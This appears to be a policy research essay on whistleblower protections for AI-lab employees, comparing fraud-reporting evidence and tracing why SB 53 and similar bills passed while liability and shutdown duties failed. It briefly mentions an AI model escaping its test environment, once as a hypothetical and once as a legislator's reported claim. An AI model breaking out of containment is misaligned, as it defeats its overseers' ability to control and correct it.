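People with a formal duty to look for fraud, such as auditors, found 35 per cent of the cases before Sarbanes-Oxley and slightly more than half afterwards. The act tightened corporate oversight in many ways, so the increase does not show what effect the whistleblower clause had. But it does suggest that formal oversight can improve, which supports pairing whistleblower protection with audits, as Illinois has done.

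There is much less evidence on whether a ban on retaliation, by itself, makes people more likely to report. Sarbanes-Oxley took effect for every public company at once, so researchers have no obvious comparison group. Moberly notes that whistleblowers had far more legal protection in 2008 than in 2001, yet they did not play a significant role in uncovering the problems behind the financial crisis. Some employees in the subprime mortgage industry did raise the alarm, but company officers, regulators and law enforcement agencies ignored them. A better-drafted law would not have fixed that, which lends weight to the complaint by AI insiders that government might not understand their warnings.

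### Paying whistleblowers

Economists have had more success measuring the effects of financial rewards for whistleblowers. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep a share of the money recovered. Dyck and colleagues found that these rewards influenced who detected fraud without increasing frivolous lawsuits, and suggested extending them to corporate fraud in general.

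Later work on the same act first cast doubt on this and then largely supported it. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) found that only 30 per cent of the lawsuits ended in settlement, and that whistleblowers had first reported the problem inside the company in only half. This raised the concern that rewards were attracting many claims without merit. But whistleblowers were less likely to report internally when their company was badly governed, and such companies were also less likely to investigate and more likely to retaliate, so going straight to the government may often have been sensible.

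*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) provides a stronger test, using appeals court decisions that had made whistleblowing more lucrative. The larger incentives led to more lawsuits and longer government investigations. They also increased the percentages of lawsuits that the government joined and that ended in a settlement. Both percentages should have fallen if the extra money had mainly attracted weak claims.

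Rewards may also deter misconduct. Heemin Lee of Baruch College compared companies by their exposure to state reward laws, and found that exposure made accounting fraud 7 per cent less likely. The SEC's programme had a similar effect, according to Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?*. The effect is modest, and some of it may be due to the protection from retaliation that these programmes also provide.

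Very large rewards for whistleblowers could leave safety flaws unfixed. Texas McCombs' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a theoretical model in which a manager discovers a safety flaw and decides whether to tell a worker, who could either fix it or report it outside the company. If the reward for reporting is too high, the manager doesn't tell the worker and the flaw remains. The model uses no data from real companies, but the risk is plausible at AI developers, which could easily share test results with fewer people.

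### The SEC's award programme

In 2010, Congress created the largest test of paying whistleblowers to report corporate fraud. If a tip leads to a successful enforcement action with sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC must pay the whistleblower 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects. The payments come from a fund financed by penalties for breaking securities law.

The SEC made 65 whistleblower awards worth more than $158 million in fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, according to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026). Bullock and Arnold put the total awarded by mid-2025 at over $2.2 billion, to more than 444 people. The 2026 awards bring that total to more than $2.3 billion.

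The SEC's total whistleblower awards vary widely by year. They fell from $255 million in fiscal 2024 to about $60 million in fiscal 2025, according to the law firm Outten & Golden (2026). Workers deciding whether to risk their careers cannot count on a payment, because it depends on the agency's priorities as well as the quality of the tip.

The programme also takes a lot of staff time. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records about 27,000 tips that year, roughly 12,000 of them from two people. The SEC turned down award claims from 275 individuals and barred five people from the programme for frivolous claims. A state attorney general's office with few AI specialists would struggle to sort through a small fraction of that many tips.

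None of the main AI bills offers a reward for giving the government useful information. SB 53, Illinois's SB 315, Utah's HB 286 and S. 1792 provide at most compensation for retaliation. S. 1792's double back pay exceeds what the worker lost, but only workers whose employers have retaliated can receive it. An AI worker could still claim an SEC award by reporting a breach of securities law, for instance if a developer deceived investors about its safety testing.

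An SEC-style reward would be difficult to add to these bills because the money has to come from a penalty, and a warning about a danger that breaks no law doesn't lead to one. Even for a violation of SB 53's transparency chapter, the maximum civil penalty is $1 million, so a reward of 10 to 30 per cent would be at most $100,000 to $300,000.

Rewards under the False Claims Act might be too small to tempt many AI researchers. Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos, in *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, estimate that someone who reports fraud under the Act can expect about $140,000, and argue that such payments help make up for lost income. That is about three months' pay for the median Anthropic engineer, according to the self-reported figures that Gitau and colleagues cite.

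### Where AI differs from corporate fraud

Most of this research concerns fraud, which usually breaks a known law and leaves records, such as accounts that an investigator can compare with bank statements. The findings apply fairly well to employees' reports that an AI developer falsified test results or ignored its published framework, because investigators can check the documents and, in California, such conduct breaches a legal duty.

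The experience of other industries transfers less well to predictions. A tester who warns that a model may escape its test environment could be right about the risk even if the model never escapes. If the developer heeds the warning and fixes the problem, there may be no proof that the tester was right. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, judges required workers to be very precise about the illegal activity they had reported, and refused to protect some who had reported general fraud instead of securities fraud. Judges that strict would find plenty to question in a forecast. Bullock and Arnold expect that even S. 1792 would probably not protect reports of highly speculative future harms.

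The job market for AI researchers is also different. Dey and colleagues found in 2019 that whistleblowers under the False Claims Act suffered less severe career damage than earlier research had suggested. An accountant who leaves one hospital company can apply to many others, but only a few companies train frontier models, and their managers often know one another. S. 1792 would ban blacklisting, but a researcher who stopped getting interviews would still have to discover and prove that blacklisting was the reason.

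## The legislative record: why this provision passed where liability and shutdown duties failed

Legislators have been more willing to forbid retaliation against AI workers than to make developers pay for harm or maintain the ability to shut down a model. The table lists the evidence from six bills. "Vetoed" and "dropped" mark proposed provisions that failed, and "none" means the bill's latest text has no such provision. "Fines for breaches" are penalties for failing to meet a duty, whether or not anyone was harmed.

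| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | S. 1792 (Congress) | FRONTIER Act (Congress) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee protection | Vetoed | Enacted, after narrowing | Dropped | Enacted | Pending | Dropped; an earlier House draft had it |
| Liability for harm | Vetoed | None; fines for breaches | None; fines for breaches | None; fines for breaches | None | Fines for breaches, pending |
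| Shutdown capability or orders | Vetoed | Dropped; it was only a duty to disclose | None | None | None | Emergency orders, pending |
| Published safety framework | Vetoed | Enacted | Enacted | Enacted | None | Pending |
| Incident reports | Vetoed | Enacted | Enacted | Enacted | None | Pending |
| Audits | Vetoed | Dropped | Dropped | Enacted, from 2028 | None | Pending |

Two of the three state laws protect employees, and none makes developers liable for harm or gives anyone a way to stop a model. But all three require developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, so transparency requirements have spread more widely than employee protections.

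The comparison also rests on less evidence than it appears to. Among these bills, only SB 1047 proposed liability for harm, and Newsom vetoed the whole bill, including its employee section. Wiener then revived the employee section without the liability provision, so California's legislators never had to vote on liability again. A provision can succeed on a second or third attempt, as audit requirements did when Illinois enacted them a year after California and New York both dropped them in 2025.

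### What SB 1047 asked of developers

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a developer would have needed safeguards in place before training began, including cybersecurity measures and the ability to shut the whole system down if the model proved dangerous. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk of doing so. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have issued guidance and set standards for the auditors whom developers had to hire.

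The attorney general could have sought penalties of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for a repeat offence, if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent risk to public safety. For a model with a computing bill of $100 million, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for a repeat. The attorney general could also have asked for damages, including punitive damages. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

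The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led much of the opposition. In a letter to Wiener, *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), the firm argued that the bill would hinder innovation and investment, weaken the United States' lead in technology and put arbitrary obstacles in the way of a competitive industry. Brice (2024), in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*, called the firm's campaign a "winning crusade". San Francisco Public Press counted 165 opponents on the industry side.

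Newsom gave different reasons for his veto. He objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also said the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large one. He wanted regulation to rest on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. None of these objections singled out liability, shutdown or employees, and Newsom wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable".

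Newsom's main objection to the bill he vetoed, that it concentrated on the largest models, also applies to SB 53, which he signed a year later. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and keeps its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The whistleblower section is a partial exception because it also covers dangers from smaller models, as Wiener pointed out at the committee hearing on 11 September 2025. Something other than scope probably made the difference for Newsom, most likely the lighter burden on developers. This is an inference from the texts of the two bills, since he did not give this reason in his veto message.

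People who wanted Newsom to sign SB 53 seem to have drawn the same inference. While the bill was on his desk, Senator Scott Wiener's office issued a press release, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, which said that SB 53 "does not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems". In a support letter that the Assembly committee printed, Anthropic contrasted the bill's disclosure duties with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". The press also remembered SB 1047 largely for liability. Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmaker Pushes AI Firms to Release Safety Policies* (2025) described it as legislation that would have held large companies liable for harm caused by their technology.

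The shutdown duty disappeared in two steps. According to the California Legislature's floor analysis, the 2 September version of SB 53 required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, but not to keep that ability. The Assembly committee's detailed list of what a framework must cover, written for the 5 September version, omits even the disclosure.

### SB 53 before and after July 2025

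From late February until early July 2025, SB 53 contained only the whistleblower section and CalCompute, a plan for a public computing cluster. Votes on the bill in that period were therefore close to a test of the whistleblower section on its own. The Senate Judiciary Committee had received no timely opposition by its April hearing. It approved the bill 13–0 and, according to LegiScan, recommended it for the consent calendar, which legislatures use for uncontroversial bills. The full Senate passed it 37–0 in May.

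The July amendments added the transparency duties. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies sent an opposition letter dated 12 July, four days after the new text. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that an Assembly committee then added third-party audits despite renewed industry objections. The trade association Chamber of Progress asked legislators to oppose SB 53 "based on its recent amendments", and the Business Software Alliance's letter, *Senate Bill 53* (2025), followed on 21 August.

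The bill later drew votes against it, but only a few. The Assembly privacy committee approved it 10–0 in July and 12–1 in September. The Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), a floor analysis, lists the Assembly's 12 September vote as 45–7.

This sequence is the best evidence that the employee section was easier to pass than the duties later added to it, though it doesn't isolate support for that section, because senators were also voting on CalCompute, a planned computing cluster. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, told the September hearing that CalCompute had received nearly universal support in both years. Some senators may have wanted the cluster and had no strong view about whistleblowers. Trade groups may also have paid little attention to a short bill in April.

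Once industry groups engaged, they opposed the employee section too, but most of their objections concerned other parts of the bill. In a joint letter, the Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained that SB 53 rewrote whistleblower law for a single industry. That complaint was one of five headings in the part of the letter that the Assembly committee printed. The other four concerned the focus on large companies, the role of firms that modify other people's models, trade secrets, and the penalties and reporting deadlines.

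### A cheap rule, but cheap for whom?

The simplest explanation, from Bullock and Arnold, is that a pure whistleblower law such as S. 1792 imposes no affirmative duties. Companies can release any models and follow any safety practices they choose, as long as they do not punish people who lawfully report wrongdoing. Bullock and Arnold think such a law is very unlikely to slow innovation significantly.

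Bullock and Arnold write that low cost "may explain" why two commentators wary of regulation, Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz and the policy analyst Dean Ball, reacted favourably to SB 53. Casado's reaction is especially significant because his firm had fought hard against SB 1047. But Bullock and Arnold were writing in June 2025, before the transparency amendments, so the reactions they cite were to a bill about whistleblowers and computing.

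Ball still viewed the bill favourably after it was expanded. TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* reports that in September he called it a "victory for reasonable voices". It also quotes a Meta spokesperson describing SB 53 as a step towards balanced regulation. Andreessen Horowitz did not come to support AI regulation in general. San Francisco Public Press reports that the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put millions of dollars into a political action committee that set out to weaken New York's bill.

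SB 53's anonymous channel probably costs large developers only a little, since several already had internal processes. The state's costs were also modest. California's Department of Justice estimated that handling incident reports, investigations and enforcement under the whole bill would cost about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, according to the Senate Rules Committee.

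Companies worried more about what protected insiders might disclose than about the cost of compliance. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, another of the sponsors, told San Francisco Public Press that AI companies pressed Wiener's team to consider the economic and public relations damage that these insiders might do by revealing proprietary information. This helps explain the removal of contractors. A developer spends almost nothing extra to refrain from punishing contractors as well as employees, so compliance costs alone would have given legislators little reason to narrow the section. But protecting contractors increases the number of people who can safely take a developer's secrets to the government.

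Cost still explains well why employee protection succeeded where SB 1047's heavier duties failed. A developer cannot know in advance what liability for a catastrophe will cost, and must spend money on a shutdown system even if it never uses it. Illinois's audits fit this explanation less well, because they are an expensive recurring duty, yet a bipartisan group of sponsors got them through the legislature in the same bill as the employee section.

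### Old laws to copy

The drafters of SB 53 and S. 1792 were able to borrow from statutes that courts had already interpreted when writing their employee protections. SB 53's sponsors promoted the bill to senators as an extension of existing protections.

Having an existing legal model does not separate the provisions that passed from those that failed, though borrowing must have made the drafting easier. Liability for harm has an even older model in negligence law. Emergency powers also have models, since American regulators can already ground aircraft and halt the sale of dangerous products. Three states enacted requirements to publish safety frameworks, although these had hardly any statutory model, only the companies' own voluntary plans.

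Existing law can also give legislators a reason to do nothing. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies argued in California that general whistleblower law was enough, and Bores's office argued much the same in New York. The argument was stronger in New York, whose general law covers dangers as well as lawbreaking, and that may be why it succeeded there. But Illinois added a special section even though its general law also covers both.

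In an interview with San Francisco Public Press, Wiener called SB 53's protection of reports about lawful but unsafe practices "a very bold new step". The newspaper replied that laws for the aviation, motor vehicle and railway industries, as well as California's law on health care, had protected such reports for years. Since Wiener thought the protection was new, he was evidently not relying on familiarity alone to win votes.

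### The scandal over OpenAI's exit agreements

The May 2024 dispute gave legislators someone to blame and a memorable example. Bullock and Arnold write that it helped convince industry employees, commentators and lawmakers that the law had gaps, and they see S. 1792 as the culmination of that concern. Grassley's 2024 letter to Sam Altman and the SB 53 sponsors' complaints about restrictive agreements support this account.

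On 17 September 2024, William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI that February, described the agreements at a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing led by the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley. According to San Francisco Public Press, Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had fired from its AI ethics team, testified at the same hearing about how isolated a potential whistleblower is when facing a rich company and its lawyers.

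The scandal's timing makes it a poor explanation for legislative success. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have protected far more workers than SB 53 does, only four months after the scandal broke. The scandal also had surprisingly little effect on SB 53's text. The law bans contracts that prevent protected disclosures, but San Francisco Public Press notes that it does not address clawing back equity, the threat that had caused the outrage. The scandal probably did more to bring the subject to legislators' attention than to determine which bills became law.

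### Sponsors who want protection and preemption

Grassley's long record on whistleblowers and the even split of S. 1792's sponsors between the parties help explain how a strong bill was written and introduced. But the bill has not passed, and the states that enacted protections did so without him.

Jay Obernolte co-leads the House companion bill, yet Bullock and Arnold describe him as the driving force behind the 2025 attempt to preempt state AI laws through the Republicans' budget reconciliation bill. A legislator who wants fewer rules for developers can still want protection for their employees. This supports the explanation that whistleblower protection won support because it places little burden on developers, since a ban on retaliation leaves a company free to build and sell what it likes.

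Obernolte's next bill, the FRONTIER Act, contains no protection against retaliation, but it revives the idea of stopping a dangerous model. He introduced it with the Democrat Lori Trahan on 23 July 2026. According to BillTrack50's summary, it would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict the development or deployment of frontier models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk.

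A warning from an outside verifier could lead to such an order. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), every "very large" developer would have to hire a licensed organisation to assess it continuously. The U.S. House text limits that category to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

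SB 1047's shutdown duty would have made developers build a way to shut a model down before training it, at their own expense, whether or not anything went wrong. An emergency order, by contrast, costs a developer nothing until an official issues it, though it could then cost a great deal. A company that had never built a reliable way to shut down its model might also find the order hard to obey.

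Other parts of the FRONTIER Act are stricter than anything California enacted. The verifiers would judge whether a developer had reduced a model's catastrophic risks enough for its expected benefits to outweigh them, a standard closer to SB 1047's ban on unreasonable risk than to SB 53's duty to disclose. Large developers could not develop or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with the Commerce Department. Fines would run up to $1 million per violation, and each further day would count as a new violation. But *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so the bill could only loosen on that point over time.

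Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the FRONTIER Act, so bipartisan sponsorship does not distinguish employee protection from a power to stop models. In return for that power, the bill offers the industry preemption. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) says the bill would set a uniform national standard that prevents "a patchwork of state regulations". CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* lists OpenAI among the opponents of SB 53 who had similarly wanted a national policy from Washington. Developers may tolerate a rarely used emergency power if the bill frees them from fifty sets of state rules, although this is a guess about their motives.

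A recent incident also gave the sponsors a timely argument. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and one of the sponsors, said in the announcement that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. The breakout cannot account for most of the bill's contents, because the bill grew out of the Great American AI Act draft published in June.

The FRONTIER Act leaves employees out, and none of the six lawmakers behind it mentions workers in the announcement. The omission is odd for Obernolte, who had backed whistleblower protection separately, and odder for Trahan, who had questioned OpenAI about its treatment of whistleblowers in 2024. The reason may be procedural, since an employment section might have brought in another committee and slowed the bill down. S. 1792 went to the Senate committee that handles labour, while LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows the FRONTIER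 Act before the House committees on energy and commerce and on science.

### The governor's experts and the governor's staff

Newsom's working group suggested in its June 2025 report that legislators consider extending whistleblower protection beyond reports of lawbreaking. At the September hearing of the Assembly privacy committee, vice chair Diane Dixon asked whether "nefarious" people would bother to obey the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the chair, answered that such people would not identify themselves but that well-meaning insiders could identify them, and that the governor's group had backed protection for those insiders (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025).

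Her answer is a documented reason for keeping the section, but it cannot explain why the section was first included, because Wiener had put it into SB 53 in February, before the group had published even a draft. Legislators also did not follow the group's advice consistently. They removed the audits although the group had stressed independent evaluation, and they set a $500 million threshold although it had cautioned against thresholds based on company size. Expert support gave legislators a good argument for provisions they already favoured, but it did not save provisions that companies disliked.

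Newsom's staff probably mattered more than his experts. Adam Billen of Encode told the September hearing that the last round of amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other stakeholders. Wiener also said he had worked intensively with the administration. These negotiations gave Newsom a chance to settle his objections before the bill reached his desk. Their testimony does not show why the employee section survived, since neither man told the committee what the governor's staff had asked for.

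### What the advocates won and lost

Supporters of SB 53 were well organised. In April the Senate Judiciary Committee listed 16 organisations in favour, most of them AI safety and technology groups. By 11 September, the Assembly committee's list had more than 50, among them the state's labour federation, the University of California, several children's safety groups, and Anthropic. The same document listed nine opponents, a small fraction of the number that fought SB 1047.

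It is hard to separate cause from effect here, because groups join bills that look likely to pass, and companies fight less fiercely against bills that require less of them. The coalition also failed to protect the parts of the bill that industry disliked most, including the audits. Two supporters with a particular interest in whistleblowers were disappointed. The Signals Network, which represents technology whistleblowers, told San Francisco Public Press that it found the narrower scope "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said that if this were the only AI safety law California ever signed, it would be "nowhere near good enough".

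The sponsors were more willing to compromise. Gandhi defended the narrower section, arguing that if too many people could use it, more would use it unfairly against companies. He said Encode took seriously the developers' wish to protect their trade secrets and avoid public disputes. A sponsor with that view could bargain with the industry, which a group devoted to whistleblowers might have found difficult.

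### Did narrowing buy the votes?

San Francisco Public Press gives the most sceptical account, arguing that the final law looks protective but leaves most insiders unprotected. The Assembly committee's list of concessions to opponents supports the core of this argument.

SB 53 protects covered employees who report a foreseeable catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt. Wiener correctly told the newspaper that the protection applied "before or after" the harm. The newspaper's comparison table marks the law as giving no protection before harm occurs, which somewhat overstates how little remained.

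The Senate had approved a much broader version of the section without a single vote against it, so the votes do not show that the section had to be narrow to pass. After the September amendments, the Chamber of Commerce and its allies thanked Wiener for his changes but still opposed the bill unless amended, and they continued to criticise the employee section. If narrowing the section helped, it more likely did so by securing Newsom's signature or by keeping the large developers from opposing the bill. Dixon asked at the hearing why those companies had taken no position, although Anthropic's lobbyist had just spoken in favour. Wiener replied that he could not speak for them.

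Who asked for which change is still unknown. Wiener said soon after the bill passed that he could not recall the details, and a spokesperson later declined to name the people involved. The newspaper requested legislative records and received letters sent to committees, but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff. The Senate Rules Committee cited an exemption that allowed, but did not require, it to withhold them. Wiener's staff confirmed that he had held discussions with the trade group TechNet and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance". Companies therefore had access to the drafting, but none of this evidence connects any company to the clause that removed contractors.

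Illinois is the strongest evidence against the idea that only a weak provision can pass. Its bill copied California's narrow section and also added a much broader protection to the state's general Whistleblower Act, and the two passed together. The bill's audit requirements apply to large developers wherever they are headquartered, so these companies had good reason to pay attention even if few frontier developers are based in Illinois.

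### Why transparency spread further

New York comes closest to a controlled comparison of the two kinds of provision. In late 2025, OpenAI and the political action committee that Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz had funded lobbied Governor Hochul to bring the RAISE Act into line with SB 53. San Francisco Public Press, citing City & State New York, reported that Hochul sent legislators a draft that replaced their whole bill with language taken almost word for word from California's law. The newspaper concluded in December that the New York bill's sponsors had successfully resisted. But the rewrite that Hochul signed in March 2026 adopted much of the California text, without SB 53's employee section.

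When companies and a governor chose California's SB 53 as their model, they took its frameworks and incident reports but left out its whistleblower protections. Part of the reason may be that SB 53 puts its transparency duties and its employee section in different state codes, which makes it easy to copy one without the other.

Anthropic's letter on SB 53 suggests why large developers could accept the bill's transparency duties. Anthropic wrote that the duties would formalise what it and many other frontier developers already did, and would stop competitors from gaining an advantage by cutting back on safety and disclosure. Wiener's office likewise described SB 53 as a way to turn the companies' voluntary commitments into law. A developer that already publishes a safety framework loses little when the state requires one, and gains some assurance that its rivals must do the same.

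Existing company practice explains more of the table than any other single factor, although this too is an inference. Several leading companies had safety frameworks and internal reporting channels before any state required them, and legislators have enacted those provisions most often. No company had volunteered to pay penalties for a catastrophe or to let the state halt its models. The whistleblower section only partly matched existing practice. Companies already had internal channels, but the right to go to the attorney general exposed them to something they could not control, and the bargaining over who qualified mattered most for that right. Illinois's audits are again the exception, because they go well beyond what most developers had agreed to do.

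Federal opposition does not explain why some provisions passed and others failed. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to sue over state AI laws and threatening to withhold broadband money from states that kept them. Neither the order nor the White House memo that preceded the failure of Utah's bill distinguished whistleblower protection from other provisions. Illinois enacted its law seven months after the order.

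In June 2025, Bullock and Arnold wrote that S. 1792 looked as likely to become law as any AI measure, because it had support in both parties and had met no substantial pushback from industry. They added that passing any federal legislation is difficult and that opponents might yet speak up. A year later, the Senate committee had taken no action on the bill. That does not necessarily mean employee protection is hard to pass, since a bill with little opposition can still fail if nobody who controls the calendar makes it a priority, and Congress has been slow on technology in general. When an Assembly member asked Wiener in September 2025 how California's law would apply to actors outside the state, he said that one federal rule would be ideal, but that Congress had never passed even a basic data privacy law and he was not holding his breath.
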